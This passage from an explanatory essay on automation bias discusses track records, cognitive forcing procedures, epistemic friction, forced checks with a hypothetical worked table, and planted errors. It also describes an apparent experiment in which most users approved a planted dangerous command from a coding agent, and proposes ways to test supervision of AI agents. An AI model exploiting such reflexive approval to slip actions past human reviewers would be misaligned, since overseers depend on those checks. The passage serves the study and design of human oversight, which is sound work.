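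Someone also has to find out which outputs were wrong. If the record includes only the errors that operators report, it omits the ones they miss, and because it looks official, people may trust its wrong figure more than they would trust their own impression. An organisation could instead have experts check a random sample of outputs, which takes time but can find errors that nobody noticed in use.

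An accurate track record can correct people's biased memory of an aid's performance, but it will not always make them check more. Someone who thinks that an aid is right 90% of the time, and then reads that the true figure is 99%, has good reason to check less. Their trust is better calibrated, but they may be more likely to miss the next error.

### Thinking before accepting advice

People can know an aid's error rate and still accept a wrong answer because they never examine the case itself. Cognitive forcing procedures interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Depending on the procedure, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited for its advice to appear, or saw the advice only if they asked for it.

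People using these procedures were less likely to follow the AI's advice when it was wrong than people who were simply shown the advice and an explanation. However, users disliked the procedures and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. Workers who can choose their own tools may therefore switch such safeguards off. The procedures were also more helpful for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

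Several experiments published in 2025 and 2026 had everyone answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the chatbot experiments and the 2025 study of X-ray reading, answering first did not always stop people from giving up correct answers to follow wrong advice. These studies had no group that saw the advice immediately, so they cannot show how much answering first helped.

Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias helps explain why. Having to answer first makes a person look at the case, which should reduce the weak form. It does less to stop the strong form, in which someone knows of contrary evidence but defers to the aid anyway. A student who works out the right answer and then drops it for the chatbot's may be showing the strong form, although deferring can be reasonable if the chatbot has a better record.

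Jovchevski and colleagues propose countering both forms with "epistemic friction", meaning features that make it harder to accept advice without reflection. One is a reflection machine, which questions people about their decision. The other is defeaters, a philosophical term for information that counts against a belief or the grounds for holding it. A program might ask a radiologist which feature of an image supports the AI's category, or point out a feature that does not fit. They argue for these tools on philosophical grounds and do not test them.

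People can also start completing a forced step by reflex. Coding agents can ask for approval before each action, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment still approved the planted dangerous command. Users can click "approve" without forming any opinion about the command. If they had to predict what it would do before seeing the agent's own description, they would find it harder to answer without reading the command. This would also take much longer, and few people would tolerate it for hundreds of routine actions.

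### Correct advice that people reject

Forced checks can make people accept fewer wrong recommendations without improving their decisions. In the earlier example, a person who is right on 80 of 100 two-choice cases disagrees with a better aid on 26 of them. The aid is right on 18 of these and the person is right on the other eight. The table shows hypothetical results for this person with and without a forced check.

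| | Without a forced check | With a forced check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the aid when it is wrong | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Follows the aid when it is right | 17 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 91 | 89 |

The forced check prevents two-thirds of the commission errors, but the person makes more mistakes overall because they also reject six more correct recommendations. An experiment that reported only commission errors would make the check look like a clear success. The check could still be an improvement if following wrong advice did more harm than rejecting correct advice, as it might if the advice was to operate.

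Forced checks also take time. If a check adds 20 seconds to each of 100 cases, it adds about 33 minutes in total. Checking only the 20 doubtful cases in the earlier example would add less than seven minutes and still cover six of the ten errors. This would combine two remedies, using the aid's confidence figure to select the cases that a person must examine. It would work only if the aid's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

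### Planted errors

An organisation could also keep failures in operators' memories by deliberately introducing them. The aid would occasionally give a recommendation known to be wrong, and the operator would learn this after accepting or rejecting it. Airport security uses a related technique called threat image projection, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then reveals to the screener that they were fake.

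Laboratory research on visual search gives some reason to expect manual periods to help. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed many more targets when targets were rare. Brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback helped them do better when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. A manual period in the flight simulation may work partly in the same way, since it briefly gives the operator many more malfunctions to catch. However, the participants searched for targets themselves, whereas a person using a decision aid also has to judge the aid's answer.

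Radiologists and people who ask chatbots for advice often learn too late, or never, whether an output was wrong. Unlike the other remedies, planted errors could allow immediate feedback, because the organisation already knows those outputs are wrong. People would then not mistake a planted error they had accepted for another success.

Planted errors also make an aid seem less reliable than it is. Suppose an aid fails once in 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants one error in every 100. An operator who remembers every error will count about 11 in 1,000 outputs and estimate the aid's reliability at 98.9% instead of 99.9%. The organisation could display the real record separately, so that operators knew the true rate but still had recent failures in mind. But they would also know that about ten of every 11 errors were harmless tests, and might mistake a real error for a test.

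The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. If they were all absurd, people might learn to catch absurd errors but still miss plausible ones. As with failures in training, the planted errors would also have to cover each function of the aid. The program would need to withdraw any planted advice before it did harm, which is easy with a command on a test computer but much harder with a patient's treatment.

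Anthropic's experiment used a planted command only to measure supervision. Researchers could test whether planted commands also improve it by giving some users one every 100 requests, with feedback, and others none. After several weeks, both groups would receive the same dangerous command in a form they had not seen before. The researchers would also need to measure how many harmless requests each group rejected and how long its work took, since a group that had become suspicious of everything would catch the command too.
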